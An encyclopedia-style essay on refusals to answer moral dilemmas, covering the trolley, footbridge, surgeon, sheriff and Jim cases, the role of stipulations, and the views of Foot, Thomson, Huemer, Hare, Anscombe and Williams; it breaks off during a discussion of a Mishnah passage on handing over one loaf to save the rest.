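# Refusing to choose in moral dilemmas: stipulated constraints, forced choice and how evasion is judged

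## What a forced choice is, and the ways of refusing one

A moral thought experiment is a short invented story that ends with a question about what somebody may or ought to do. The author describes a situation and fixes what the people in it know and can do. The reader imagines the scene, lets it play out and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the method in general in roughly this way, in physics as much as in ethics.

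Many people, given such a story, do not answer the question. They object that things would never happen like that, find a way out that the author did not mention, or prefer not to say. Philosophers disagree about whether these replies are evasions or good answers, partly because the word "forced" is ambiguous. A person can be unable to avoid a choice for quite different reasons.

### The trolley, the footbridge and the surgeon

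Most of the argument centres on three stories. Philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the decision to a passer-by instead. The brakes have failed and the driver has fainted, but the passer-by is standing next to a switch that can turn the trolley away from the five and onto the one.

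In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge above the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. There is no switch, but a small shove would drop him in front of the trolley. The trolley would kill him and stop before it reached the five people.

In the third story, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs (two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart). A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. Cutting him up would save all five, but the surgeon has asked him and he has said no.

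Everyone Thomson asked about these cases said that the driver may turn the trolley, but that you may not push the man and the surgeon may not operate. Yet in each case, acting would kill one person and save five. Philosophers call the problem of explaining this difference the trolley problem, a name that goes back to Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. Agreement is less complete outside her circle. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which one person in five disapproved of throwing the switch, and fewer than a third thought that saving the five justified the killing in the contrasting cases. Dowding also notes that Thomson later changed her mind about the passer-by.

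### What the stipulations are for

A stipulation is a fact or limit that a thought experiment's author sets as true in the case. The trolley stories have many. In Thomson's telling of the driver's case, the track runs through a valley with steep sides, the brakes do not work, and the man on the side track cannot get clear in time. Her surgeon is so good that the organs he transplants always take. Most of these details are there to rule out ways of avoiding the choice. Foot jokes about the practice when she retells an old story of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. The obvious thing to do is to wait until he gets thinner, but "philosophers have arranged" for floodwater to be rising behind them, and for the party to have a stick of dynamite.

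Dowding lists five uses of imaginary cases: to illustrate a point, to serve as an analogy, to draw a comparison, to test a general theory, and to represent the structure of a larger problem. The trolley cases work mainly by comparison. Foot compared her tram driver with a judge who can prevent a riot, and the deaths of five hostages, only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases set one life against five, but the verdicts are opposite, so something besides the numbers must matter. Foot proposed that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, and so should injure as few people as he can, while the judge would be injuring someone in order to aid others. She held that the duty not to injure is in general stricter than the duty to bring aid.

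Thomson's passer-by tests that proposal. If he leaves the switch alone, he injures nobody and only fails to save five people. On a principle like Foot's, he should therefore not throw it, but Thomson thought it was permissible to do so.

An argument of this sort works only if the cases match in every respect except the one under study. A reader who assumes that the workmen might jump clear, or that the police will come for the surgeon, may judge the cases differently for reasons unrelated to injury and aid. Philosophers therefore add stipulations. Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006) takes a version of the surgeon's case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which adds that there is no other way to save any of the five, that all of them will come out healthy, and that nobody will learn where the organs came from.

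Foot acknowledged that her case is tidier than real life, where it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the narrow track would die. He might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and cling on while the tram went by. She set this uncertainty aside on purpose because, she argued, outcomes in medicine are sometimes so certain that talk of probabilities would be a quibble.

### Events, logic and format

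Events force a choice when something happens whether or not the agent decides. The trolley will reach the five men even if the passer-by is still thinking, and the water in the cave will keep rising.

A choice is logically forced when the options cover every possibility. The passer-by will either throw the switch or not throw it, and this would be true even if the trolley were standing still.

A question's format forces a choice when respondents can select only from the listed options. If a questionnaire has one box for "turn the trolley" and another for "do not turn it", respondents cannot give a different answer, even if they have plenty of time and other actions might be possible in the situation described.

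Two famous passages about religious belief show how easy it is to confuse the first two of these. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal, in *Pensées*, argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists and that everyone must therefore bet on it. He imagines an objector who says that both bettors are wrong and that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies that betting is not optional: "You are embarked." (A different English translation, *Pascal's Wager*, has "you have joined the game".) Both phrases describe someone who has already started. God either exists or does not, but that alone forces nobody to bet, just as people watching a coin toss need not bet on it even though the coin must land heads or tails. On the most natural reading, events force the bet, because the objector is already living a life that will end, with eternal happiness at stake.

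The American philosopher William James defined a forced option in *The Will to Believe* (1896). An option is a decision between two hypotheses. It is "genuine" when both hypotheses are live possibilities for the person deciding, the stakes are momentous, and the option is forced. Most of his examples are of options that are not forced. If you are told to go out with your umbrella or without it, you can stay at home. If you are told to love James or hate him, you can be indifferent, and if you are told to call his theory true or false, you can decline to judge it. But "either accept this truth or go without it" is forced because there is no third possibility. Such an option is forced by logic, since it rests on what James calls "a complete logical disjunction".

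The last example is slightly slippery, because its second alternative is worded to include a person who suspends judgement. He escapes "true or false" but not "accept or go without". Almost any choice can be made forced in this way, by rewriting one option as the absence of the other. James defines a forced option by logic, so he needs a separate premise to show that a person loses anything by abstaining. Later in the essay he argues that if religion is true, the person who waits for more evidence loses its benefits just as surely as the person who rejects it, like a man who hesitates for ever over a proposal of marriage. The essay ends with a passage from the judge James Fitzjames Stephen about travellers on a mountain pass in a snowstorm, who will freeze if they stand still.

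In the trolley problem, both events and logic force the passer-by to choose, but no workman will die if the reader of the story puts the page down. Like James's listener, who may decline to judge a theory, the reader can decline to answer, and if anything constrains the reply, it is the format of the question. Even if the passer-by has to choose, it takes a further argument to show that the reader does too.

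### Kinds of refusal

Here, "refusal" means any reply to a dilemma that does not pick one of the offered options. These replies differ a good deal.

- Disputing the facts: "The brakes would work." People do this without noticing. Dowding describes a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt put to his subjects, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Almost all of the subjects called it wrong. Pressed for reasons, they pointed to the danger to a child or to psychological harm, both of which the story had ruled out.
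- Adding an option: "I would shout to the men on the track." Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, blocks this reply by asking readers to suppose that the workmen wear thick ear protection. Thomson closes a similar exit in the hospital when she has the surgeon ask the young man for his organs and the young man decline.
- Calling the case underdescribed: "Who are these people, and how did they get there?" Thomson concedes that the answer could matter. The five might be gangsters dressed as workmen who have tied the one man to the side track, in which case it might be better to let the trolley run on. She deals with the worry by giving her verdict on the condition that other things are equal.
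- Declining to give a verdict: "I understand the case, and I am not going to say which he should do." The person accepts every stipulation and still withholds an answer, perhaps from uncertainty, perhaps because they think that neither answer would be right.
- Declining even to consider the question: "I don't make puzzles out of people's deaths." One may also dismiss the story as a useless fiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as one of two courses open to someone who dislikes where a thought experiment leads. The other is to rewrite it.

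The boundaries are not sharp. Simkulet doubts that a bystander could really push a man that heavy off a bridge and derail a trolley with him. This seems to dispute the facts, but he uses it to support a more general worry that moral intuitions are unreliable in strange cases, which is a reason to withhold a verdict even if the push would work. Tossing a coin is also hard to classify. Thomson thinks the philosopher John Taurek might tell the driver to do this. A coin toss selects neither track in advance, so by the definition above it is a refusal of the kind that adds an option, but it is also a definite answer to what the driver ought to do.

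### Which question is the refuser refusing?

Someone who asks "What about the trolley?" may want to know what you would do, what you ought to do, or which outcome is worse. The answers can differ. Someone may be fairly sure that they would freeze at the switch and also believe that they ought to throw it. Someone else may say "I could never push him" as a prediction about themselves, and the listener may mistake it for a moral judgement.

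The surgeon's case separates the second and third questions. People who readily accept that five deaths are a worse outcome than one still say that the surgeon must not operate. In a variant by Thomson, the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients because they had named him in their wills, and he now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, which is a worse thing to have done than killing one in a misguided attempt to save them. Thomson thinks that he still may not kill the young man. She concludes that ranking acts from better to worse does not by itself settle what a person is permitted to do, and the same is at least as clearly true of ranking outcomes.

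"Ought" also needs dividing, into what a person may do and what they must do. Thomson asked whether the driver *may* turn the trolley. Everyone said yes, but only some thought that he *must*, and others felt uneasy about his turning it at all. The reply "he may do either" fully answers Thomson's question, but it can sound like a refusal to someone who wanted to know what the driver is required to do. A person who refuses one of the three questions may still be willing to answer another. For instance, they may agree that five deaths are worse than one but decline to say what anybody should do about it.

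People have defended four views of refusing to choose. The first is that anyone who answers a dilemma must accept its stipulated constraints, so a reply that changes them answers a different question. The second is that refusing can itself be the morally right answer. The third, held by some philosophers, is that certain cases do not deserve a verdict, and that the fault then lies with the case rather than with the person who declines it. The fourth is that we can judge a refuser by their counterfactual choice, meaning the option they would have taken if they had faced the dilemma and been unable to refuse.

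## The view that stipulated constraints bind whoever answers

People who think that stipulations bind reject answers that deny the stated facts of a case. In one version of the surgeon's story, nobody will ever learn where the organs came from. Replying that somebody always finds out may be true of real hospitals, but they say it doesn't answer the question, because in the story nobody does. They defend this view with two arguments, one about logic and one about what is required to compare cases.

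### Why a case that never happens can refute a theory

The philosopher Michael Huemer set out the logic in an essay against Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand. Objectivists, he complained, usually object to invented cases on the ground that they do not represent reality. The economics blog EconLog reprinted his reply. Most arguments from thought experiments in ethics, according to Huemer, have this form:

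1. If moral theory T were true, it would be right to do A in situation S.
2. It would be wrong to do A in situation S.
3. Therefore T is false.

This argument is a variant of modus tollens, the rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. The theory that the right act is always the one that saves the most lives implies that the surgeon, in his predicament, should kill the young man for his organs. The surgeon should not kill him, so the theory is false.

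The claim that S never happens contradicts neither premise, because both are about what would be right if S happened. People know many such things about situations that will never arise. Huemer knew that he would own more clothes if he lived in Alaska, while also knowing that he did not live there. The conclusion, however, is unconditional. T is a claim about every situation, so a single situation in which it gives the wrong answer makes it false, even if no surgeon is ever in that situation.

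Huemer had said that he meant "if" in the ordinary sense, on which it is true that he would own more clothes if he were in Alaska and false that he would own fewer. He did not mean what logicians call the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false. One commenter on the blog thought the argument was invalid, and it would be if its premises were material conditionals. For a situation S that never occurs, "if S happens, A is right" and "if S happens, A is wrong" would both be true, and T could be true as well.

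Someone who wants to keep T can argue that it does not really recommend A in S, or accept that A would be right, however bad it sounds. They can also narrow the theory. Another commenter, Hansjörg Walther, pointed out that a person who has claimed that something holds in all cases can retreat to saying that it holds in all the cases we can expect to meet, and an outlandish example does not refute the narrower claim. This is a fair reply, and the narrower claim may be all that anyone needs for practical purposes. But it concedes the original argument, because it gives up T as first stated.

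Answering a dilemma as stipulated often concedes less than people fear. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) discusses the ticking bomb story, in which torturing a prisoner is certain to save thousands of lives. A reader who says that torture would be permissible there has given up the principle that torture is always wrong, but can still believe that it is almost certainly wrong in any real case. Stoner and Swartwood think that drawing a policy from the story would misuse it. How far a verdict carries over to other situations (the case's external validity) is a separate question from whether the reader has answered.

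### Changing one thing at a time

Even if the logic is sound, one might prefer to argue from real examples. Huemer objects that real examples hardly ever differ in only one respect. He borrows a case from David Hume, who imagined that everybody's money doubled overnight. Nobody would be richer, because there would be as many goods and workers as before, and sellers could double their prices. No government could run this experiment, since new money always reaches some people before others and disturbs something else along the way. Hume assumed away these disturbances to see what the quantity of money does by itself.

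Frances Kamm defended the same practice in ethics in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Real cases often lack the factors a philosopher wants to study, or contain others as well. She argued that to compare the weight of two factors, it is better to consider a case that contains only those two.

The standard example is a pair of stories by James Rachels, from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Rachels was attacking the American Medical Association's position that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. He thought people held it because they believed killing is in itself worse than letting die. Stoner and Swartwood quote both stories. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he creeps into the bathroom, drowns the child and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in, the child slips, hits his head and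 falls face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the child's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and the child drowns. Jones seems to have behaved just as badly as Smith. The stories differ only in that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die, and Rachels concluded that this difference does not matter in itself.

As with the trolley cases, a reader who restores details the author excluded ruins the comparison. In reality, Jones might have frozen in shock, or a pathologist might have found bruises on Smith's victim, but then the two stories would also differ in motive or in the risk of arrest.

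A well-controlled pair of cases can still lead to a bad inference. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. In Kagan's first case, Ludwig sees Sylvia drowning and leaves her because the rocks would damage his boat. In the second, his boat is about to hit Sylvia, and he stays on course because turning would take him onto the rocks. Kagan expects us to think it worse to run her down. Foot has a similar pair, in which a rescuer hurrying to save five people from the tide either drives past a man who needs help or drives over a man who is stuck in the road. Stoner and Swartwood conclude that Rachels's stories work only against somebody who thinks that killing is always worse than letting die, and they see no reason to suppose that his opponents typically thought so. Kagan and Foot built their pairs as strictly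 as Rachels built his, and doubting whether Jones would really have stood by would not have uncovered the fault in Rachels's inference.

Teachers like to compare thought experiments with laboratory work, but Stoner and Swartwood warn that the comparison is loose. A reader's verdict doesn't measure anything outside the reader, but a story can show people that two of their own beliefs conflict. A first-year student may believe that morality requires us to save as many lives as we can, then hear about the transplant surgeon and discover that she also believes he must not operate. She then has to give up one of those beliefs. If she talks about blood types instead, she keeps both and never learns that they conflict.

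### The traveller and the tissue types

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a reply of this sort in his post "The Least Convenient Possible World" (2009). He had told a friend a version of the surgeon's story and asked whether it would be moral to save ten dying patients by killing a healthy traveller who walks into the hospital. The friend said no, because people often reject organs from strangers and the patients would probably die anyway. Alexander accepted the biology but asked what the friend would do in the least convenient possible world, where everyone's tissue matched everyone else's, and the friend would not say.

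The friend's objection was tissue rejection, which has nothing to do with killing. If that were his only objection, he should approve of the operation as soon as a good match came in. He probably would not. In that case, tissue rejection was not his real reason, and he still does not know what his real reason is.

Alexander allows two replies to the revised case. You may reject the whole basis of the argument, so that no change in the facts would move you, or you may accept it and say that a particular fact keeps it from applying to the real world. He does not let you name the fact and stop there. Once you accept the argument, you are committed to acting on it in whatever way the facts allow. In the discussion under the post, one participant considered someone who agrees that we should relieve suffering even at great personal sacrifice, but who gives nothing to charity because aid makes populations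 grow and so causes more suffering later. If that person means it, they should be spending nearly all their income on condoms for poor countries.

The technique caught on in the online forum where Alexander posted it. *Least Convenient Possible World* (Vladimir_Nesov, a_soulless_automaton and Grognor, 2012) describes its purpose as intellectual honesty, since an objection that holds even when every circumstance is against it is less likely to be a rationalisation. A related suggestion was to accept whatever answer people give and ask what would have to change before they approved of the killing.

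Alexander's readers immediately looked for ways to spare the traveller. One proposed that the ten patients draw lots and that the loser supply organs to the other nine. Another replied that in the least convenient world only the traveller's blood type suits all ten. Somebody then suggested waiting for one of the patients to die and using that patient's organs, so a further reader stipulated that the patients were also incompatible with one another. One participant instead objected that patients who enter a lottery do so willingly, while the doctor would be sacrificing the traveller by force. That reason holds whatever anyone's tissue type, and it is the kind of reason Alexander was trying to get his friend to give.

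Another reader called the method dangerous because people who constantly reason as if we lived in the least convenient world may stop looking for creative solutions to real problems. Some philosophers similarly complain that trolley stories leave no room for resourcefulness, which is a large part of practical wisdom. Stoner and Swartwood do not dispute that the stories usually leave it out, but reply that a story can expose a conflict in a reader's beliefs whether or not the reader is wise. The reader who called the method dangerous offered no evidence that it stops people looking for solutions, and it is not obvious why it should, since a doctor can say what she would do if there were no other donor and still look for one.

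### Changing the subject

TimS (2012), in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, argued that rejecting a hypothetical's stipulations changes the subject, and began with an example from criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a man kills knowingly only if he is aware that his act is practically certain to cause death. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, sincerely believing that the salt he has thrown over his shoulder will keep everyone in the building safe. Charlie dies. Under the Code, Bob did not kill him knowingly. A jury would convict Bob because it would not believe him, but the question was what "knowingly" means, and a student who keeps talking about juries will not find out. In TimS's view, people who say they would call the police about the trolley also fail to address the question they were asked.

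Several readers defended resisting hypotheticals. One wrote that hypotheticals are typically attempts to get an answer that the questioner can use against you. Another gave the example "But what if having a gun was the only way to kill Hitler?", which nobody asks out of curiosity. If an author builds the conclusion into the terms of a story, anyone who accepts those terms has already lost the argument. TimS agreed that people should dodge loaded questions or, better, say openly that the questions are loaded. TimS later restated the thesis as a request that people notice and justify a change of subject. One participant reported that a prepared speech for reluctant listeners worked "poorly". In it, the participant told them that they evidently did not trust the participant's motives, that this was fair, and that the topic could wait until the participant had earned their trust.

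Some of these disputes disappear if the questioner says what the question is for. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each decide whether to betray the other. People asked what they would do may say they would try to escape, but that would not answer the question of which offered choice gives the shorter sentence. One reader who recommended stating the purpose admitted that this is harder in ethics, where the questioner often wants to see which considerations a person will raise.

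With these concessions the rule becomes fairly modest, binding only people who answer. Someone can say "I think this is a trap, and I am not going to answer" without breaking it. But someone who says "I would call the police", and believes that this deals with the trolley, has broken it.

One reader raised a deeper objection, that philosophers use intuitions about strange cases to learn about morality, but those are the cases where we should expect our ordinary moral reflexes to fail. A person who refuses to discuss them may be returning to the intended subject. Utilitarians had raised the same worry some fifty years earlier, in an argument about a sheriff.

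### The sheriff and the innocent man

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In 1963 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey attacked this view with a story that closely resembles Foot's case of the judge. Riots will kill hundreds of people in a small town unless the sheriff frames an innocent man and executes him. J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, discusses the story in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973).

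The usual defence is to deny that utilitarianism recommends the execution. Somebody might discover the fraud, people would lose respect for the law, and the damage would be worse than the riots. Smart thinks this will usually be true of actual sheriffs. But McCloskey could rule it out by stipulating that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody would find out, and Smart concedes that a critic can always strengthen the story until the utilitarian has to admit what the theory implies. The objection that such a case is unlikely fails because McCloskey needed only a logical possibility. McCloskey also argued that applying the test of happiness to general rules instead of single acts does not help, because an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, McCloskey (1965) held that we must settle which punishment is just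 before we can say which punishments are permissible.

Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, agreed with McCloskey that moving from acts to rules was no answer, but he held that McCloskey's fanciful stories lose much of their force because readers bring the real world in with them. Someone may read "nobody will find out" and still react as they would to an actual sheriff, whose lies might well come to light. If so, their horror is a response to a case that McCloskey did not describe. The rule about stipulations that stops a utilitarian from bringing back the risk of discovery also applies to the critics who rely on it, and it is not clear that anyone can shut out that risk just by reading that it is absent. Psychologists have since tested whether readers accept what a story stipulates. Sprigge also expected utilitarianism to conflict with ordinary moral feeling in places,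 since a theory that always agreed with it could not be used to criticise it.

Smart accepted the story as told, and accepted that the sheriff ought to frame the innocent man. McCloskey had written that Smart alone among contemporary utilitarians was "happy" to adopt this solution, and Smart objected to the word. He hoped the case would never be more than a logical possibility. He thought we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do such a thing, and that a utilitarian might consistently prefer to be too squeamish to do it. But he found the opposite verdict unpalatable too, since anyone who forbids the execution must be prepared to let hundreds of people die painfully.

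Smart answered the question that McCloskey had asked, whether or not his verdict was right. He accepted the premise of the modus tollens about what the theory implies, but denied that the act would be wrong. He argued that we should test our feelings about particular cases against our general principles, because the feelings may be left over from childhood training. He admitted that the same might be true of his attachment to the general principle.

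In *Moral Conflicts*, R. M. Hare (1978) explained how somebody can accept the case and still not trust the horror it produces. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level we follow fairly simple principles learned in childhood, such as "keep your promises", and feel bad when we break them. At the critical level we choose between such principles, using facts and logic but no moral intuitions. We should choose them for how well they work in the cases people are likely to meet. He compares this with deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one, and a story about a driver who would have burned to death in his belt is no reason to stop.

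On Hare's account, our intuition against killing the innocent is sound because it gives acceptable answers in common cases. A well-brought-up person will feel it just as strongly in an uncommon case, whether or not the killing is wrong there, so the feeling is little evidence that it is wrong. Hare makes fun of the stipulation (his sheriff knows that the truth will never come out, "do not ask me how"), but he does not reject hypothetical cases. He holds that judging one situation commits us to the same judgement about any situation exactly like it, including imaginary ones.

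Hare later invented a case himself. In the land of Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, and the free but poor citizens of a neighbouring island regularly ask to become slaves. Hare concluded that it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba, but added that human nature makes such a place very unlikely. Alexander would have allowed that reply, because Hare accepts the argument and then identifies the fact that keeps it from applying.

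Hare's account explains why we would feel horror at the execution even if it were right, but it does not show that the execution is right. Hare relies on critical thinking for that. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, doubts that critical thinking is as free of moral intuitions as Hare supposes, and suspects that Hare's utilitarianism itself rests on such an intuition. Munzer adds that philosophers who do use intuitions can first discard any that probably come from prejudice or bad information. If the feeling about the sheriff survived that test, it would count for more than Hare allows.

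### Stipulations that cannot bind

Defenders of invented cases agree that stipulations fail when they contradict one another, because there is then nothing to judge. For example, nobody can double the mass of a rock while keeping its volume and density the same, so no answer about such a rock would be right or wrong. Contradictory stipulations also undermine the modus tollens argument against T. On the usual account of counterfactuals, every claim about what would happen under an impossible supposition is true. A would then be both right and wrong in S, so the case could not refute T.

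Contradictions can be hard to spot. In another of Alexander's examples, a perfectly reliable being announces that either God does not exist or the Catholics are right about everything. Alexander asks whether an atheist who rejects Pascal's wager would now convert. Some readers answered that Catholic doctrine contradicts itself. If they are right, the announcement implies that God does not exist.

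Authors also cannot stipulate what a theory recommends, though they may stipulate the facts of the case. A commenter on EconLog claimed that Huemer's form of argument would refute any theory T. The commenter imagined an act that is good according to T and kills four million innocent people in agony. Nobody should do it, the argument goes, so T is false. Another commenter replied, more or less, that if T forbids killing four million innocent people, no act fits the description.

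Stipulations that remove what the question was about are harder to deal with. Huemer was arguing against egoism, the view that people should do whatever is in their own interest. Daniel Kendrick, who defended the Objectivists on EconLog, describes Huemer's case, in which an egoist with a disintegration ray finds a homeless person in the way on the walk to work. Egoists reply that killers get caught and feel guilty, and that the victim might have been of some value to them later. Huemer stipulates all of this away. Kendrick objects that these facts are the egoist's reasons for calling the killing wrong, and that nobody can remove them and leave the rest of the world unchanged, any more than water could freeze at 50 degrees with nothing else different. He thinks the killing would be necessary and moral in a world so bleak that an innocent stranger was worthless to everyone. He probably overstates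 how much of the world would have to change, since it seems that one person could get away with one murder in the world as it is. But if an author has removed every reason that a theory gives against an act, it is fair to ask whether readers who still recoil have really set those reasons aside.

The surgeon's case raises a similar difficulty about secrecy. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, an online essay, argues that the story works only if people who judge acts by their consequences care only about the immediate ones. One can reply by stipulating that nobody will ever suspect the doctor. A reader pointed out that this requires a doctor who knows vastly more than everyone else alive, which is a much stranger story than the original one about a check-up.

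Stipulated certainty causes the most trouble. One critic of TimS's post had taken a moral quiz in which the only way to save five children from a burning building was to stab a fireman with a piece of glass and pull him off his ladder, so that his body would break their fall. The quiz told people to assume that this would work, but the critic doubted that anyone could be even 1 per cent confident of such a plan. Another reader pointed out that uncertainty does not excuse people from choosing. The five people on the trolley track may be dummies, but so may the one on the other track, and you still have to decide whether to pull the switch. But if the question is how far to trust your own conviction that you must stab a fireman, stipulating that you are right already answers it.

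## The view that refusing can be the right moral answer

Smart and McCloskey disagreed about whether the sheriff should frame an innocent man, but both thought the question deserved a careful answer. Other philosophers think a decent person would not consider framing him at all, and that even starting to weigh the option is a moral mistake.

### Anscombe on what should not be open to question

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known statement of this view. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she thought that getting a court to punish a man for something he clearly did not do was unjust in all circumstances, and that anyone who disputed this was only pretending not to know what "unjust" means. Other acts are unjust only in normal circumstances. Seizing a man's machine usually wrongs him, but perhaps not if blowing it up would divert a flood. Expected consequences can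 therefore settle whether taking the machine is unjust, but they do not affect whether having the innocent man punished is unjust.

Anscombe complained that English moral philosophers could grant that framing an innocent person was unjust and still ask whether it might sometimes be "morally right". She wrote of anyone who really thinks, in advance, that this is an open question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

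Anscombe explains "in advance" in a footnote, where she says that someone who has the same thought in the actual situation is "merely a normally tempted human being". She is therefore harder on the calm philosopher than on the frightened official, although most people would trust the philosopher's judgement more.

When she read the paper aloud, somebody put a case to her in which a government must try, sentence and execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She answers in a footnote that it would be strange to have much hope of averting a war by giving in to men who made such a demand. Her main objection, though, is that the case assumes only two possible courses, compliance and open defiance, and nobody can know that beforehand. The government might, for instance, stall by pretending to comply while it secretly arranged the man's escape.

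Anscombe's verdict does not depend on the escape plan. Someone who thinks that stipulations bind will object that the plan adds an option, and will stipulate that the prison is escape-proof. But on her account a just man habitually refuses to take part in injustice, whatever he fears will follow. She mentioned the plan because she distrusted how such cases affect the people who discuss them. Earlier in the essay she suggested that the point of improbable cases seems to be to get somebody to decide, hypothetically, to do something bad. She did not doubt, though she offered no evidence, that this made people more willing to consent to similar acts, or to praise those who commit them, in far less desperate circumstances.

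According to the Integrity Project's *Elizabeth Anscombe* (2015), Anscombe had come across the moral philosophy she was attacking while preparing to teach a course of Philippa Foot's. In another piece, Anscombe asked whether Oxford moral philosophy corrupted the young. She answered that it did not, because society was already thoroughly corrupt and the philosophers merely flattered it.

The obvious objection is that if the government refuses and the bombs fall, millions of people die so that it can avoid doing wrong. Anscombe replied that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, but not for those of their good ones. Suppose that a man who supports a child must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that we are as responsible for what we foresee as for what we intend. On that view,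 the man must weigh the harm to the child against the disgrace, and Anscombe thought that once he started doing so, he would reasonably consider only consequences. She wanted to keep him from starting. The point of a strict prohibition, she wrote, is that "you are not to be tempted by fear or hope of consequences".

On this view, refusing to calculate is part of reasoning well. Frey (2020) reads the whole essay this way, arguing that its separate claims all depend on one thought, that any sound account of practical reason needs absolute prohibitions.

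### Jim and the twenty captives

Bernard Williams wrote the other half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, in reply to Smart. In his most famous example, a botanist called Jim wanders into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers have lined up twenty Indians against a wall. The captain explains that he picked them at random and is about to have them shot to discourage protests against the government. Since Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty.

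Jim considers grabbing a gun, but this would clearly only get everyone killed, including him. The captives and the other villagers beg him to accept.

Williams knew that examples like this one exclude alternatives and leave out how anyone came to be in the situation. He thought readers had to accept this or rework the case in a richer form. He warned that people who reject every imagined case may be unable to discuss real ones either, because we discuss a real decision partly by asking what we would think if the facts were a little different.

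Utilitarianism implies that Jim should obviously shoot, but Williams disputed that the answer is obvious. If Jim declines, Pedro does the killing, and a captain who then told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. But utilitarians hold that Jim is as responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as for deaths he causes, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. He thought it left out the difference between what Jim does and what Pedro does.

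Williams denied that accusing Jim of being squeamish at the expense of nineteen lives gives Jim any new reason to shoot, though he admitted that the accusation can unnerve people. Jim is horrified because he thinks that shooting the man would be wrong. If he treats his horror as just an unpleasant feeling, it will count for very little beside nineteen lives, but he and the utilitarian disagree about whether he should treat it that way.

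Williams's case of Jim, often cited in defence of refusing, supports it only weakly. Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" that Jim should shoot. If Jim declined, he would still be choosing one of the captain's two options, with a known result. Williams came closer to defending a refusal to choose when he doubted that Jim could reach a reasoned decision in the time he had, and added that even trying to might not be decent with the people in question standing there.

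### What it means to call an act unthinkable

Elsewhere in the same essay, Williams describes a man for whom some acts are unthinkable. They do not occur to him, and he would consider it dishonourable or absurd even to treat them as options. Similarly, most parents who are short of money never consider selling a child, and we would think worse of a father who weighed the price against the loss, even if he then decided not to sell.

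The man also refuses to consider what he would do in certain situations. He can imagine them, but they are so monstrous that he thinks it insane to expect moral reasoning to produce an answer, and insane or frivolous to spend time looking for one. He thinks a situation has to be minimally sane before it makes sense to reason about it. Williams contrasts him with the utilitarian, who will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. People who urge us to "think the unthinkable", a phrase Williams takes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, usually suppose that anyone who refuses, as this man does, is a coward.

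Finding a case unthinkable differs from following an absolute rule. Someone whose rule is never to kill the innocent can think through a monstrous case and still conclude that he must not kill, however terrible the consequences. Someone who finds the case unthinkable reaches no verdict on it, not even that refraining would be right. He thinks it can no longer matter morally what happens.

Williams did not accept absolute rules himself. He thought it might be sensible to believe that, for any type of act, one can imagine consequences awful enough to overturn the usual verdict. He could not see how anyone could have much faith in a list of acts that are always wrong unless they thought it had supernatural backing. But he took seriously a worry very like Anscombe's. People who give up the idea that some acts are ruled out completely begin to compare extreme cases and ask what each would justify.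 Once they are used to this, an ordinary case seems to differ from an extreme one only in degree, and it starts to look irrational not to calculate there too. Williams suggested this as a possible psychological connection, and he insisted that nobody is logically bound to go from the first step to the last.

Raimond Gaita sided with Anscombe in *Good and Evil: An Absolute Conception* (1991). He argued that some moral claims are not fit for serious discussion, and that philosophers who pride themselves on following an argument wherever it leads may be showing bad judgement rather than courage.

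### Handing over one to save the rest

Rabbis in Roman Palestine discussed and ruled on a dilemma with the same structure as Jim's. The earliest version is in the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law from around the year 200. In the Posen Library's translation, *Mishnah Terumot*, the passage begins with a man carrying loaves of *terumah*, the part of the produce set aside for priests, which has to stay ritually pure. A gentile demands one loaf to defile and threatens to defile them all if the man refuses. Rabbi Eliezer says the man should let him defile them all, while Rabbi Joshua says he should put one loaf on a rock. The notes to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Terumot.8.4.11* explain that Joshua also forbids handing the loaf over for this purpose, but wants to save as much as the letter of the law allows.

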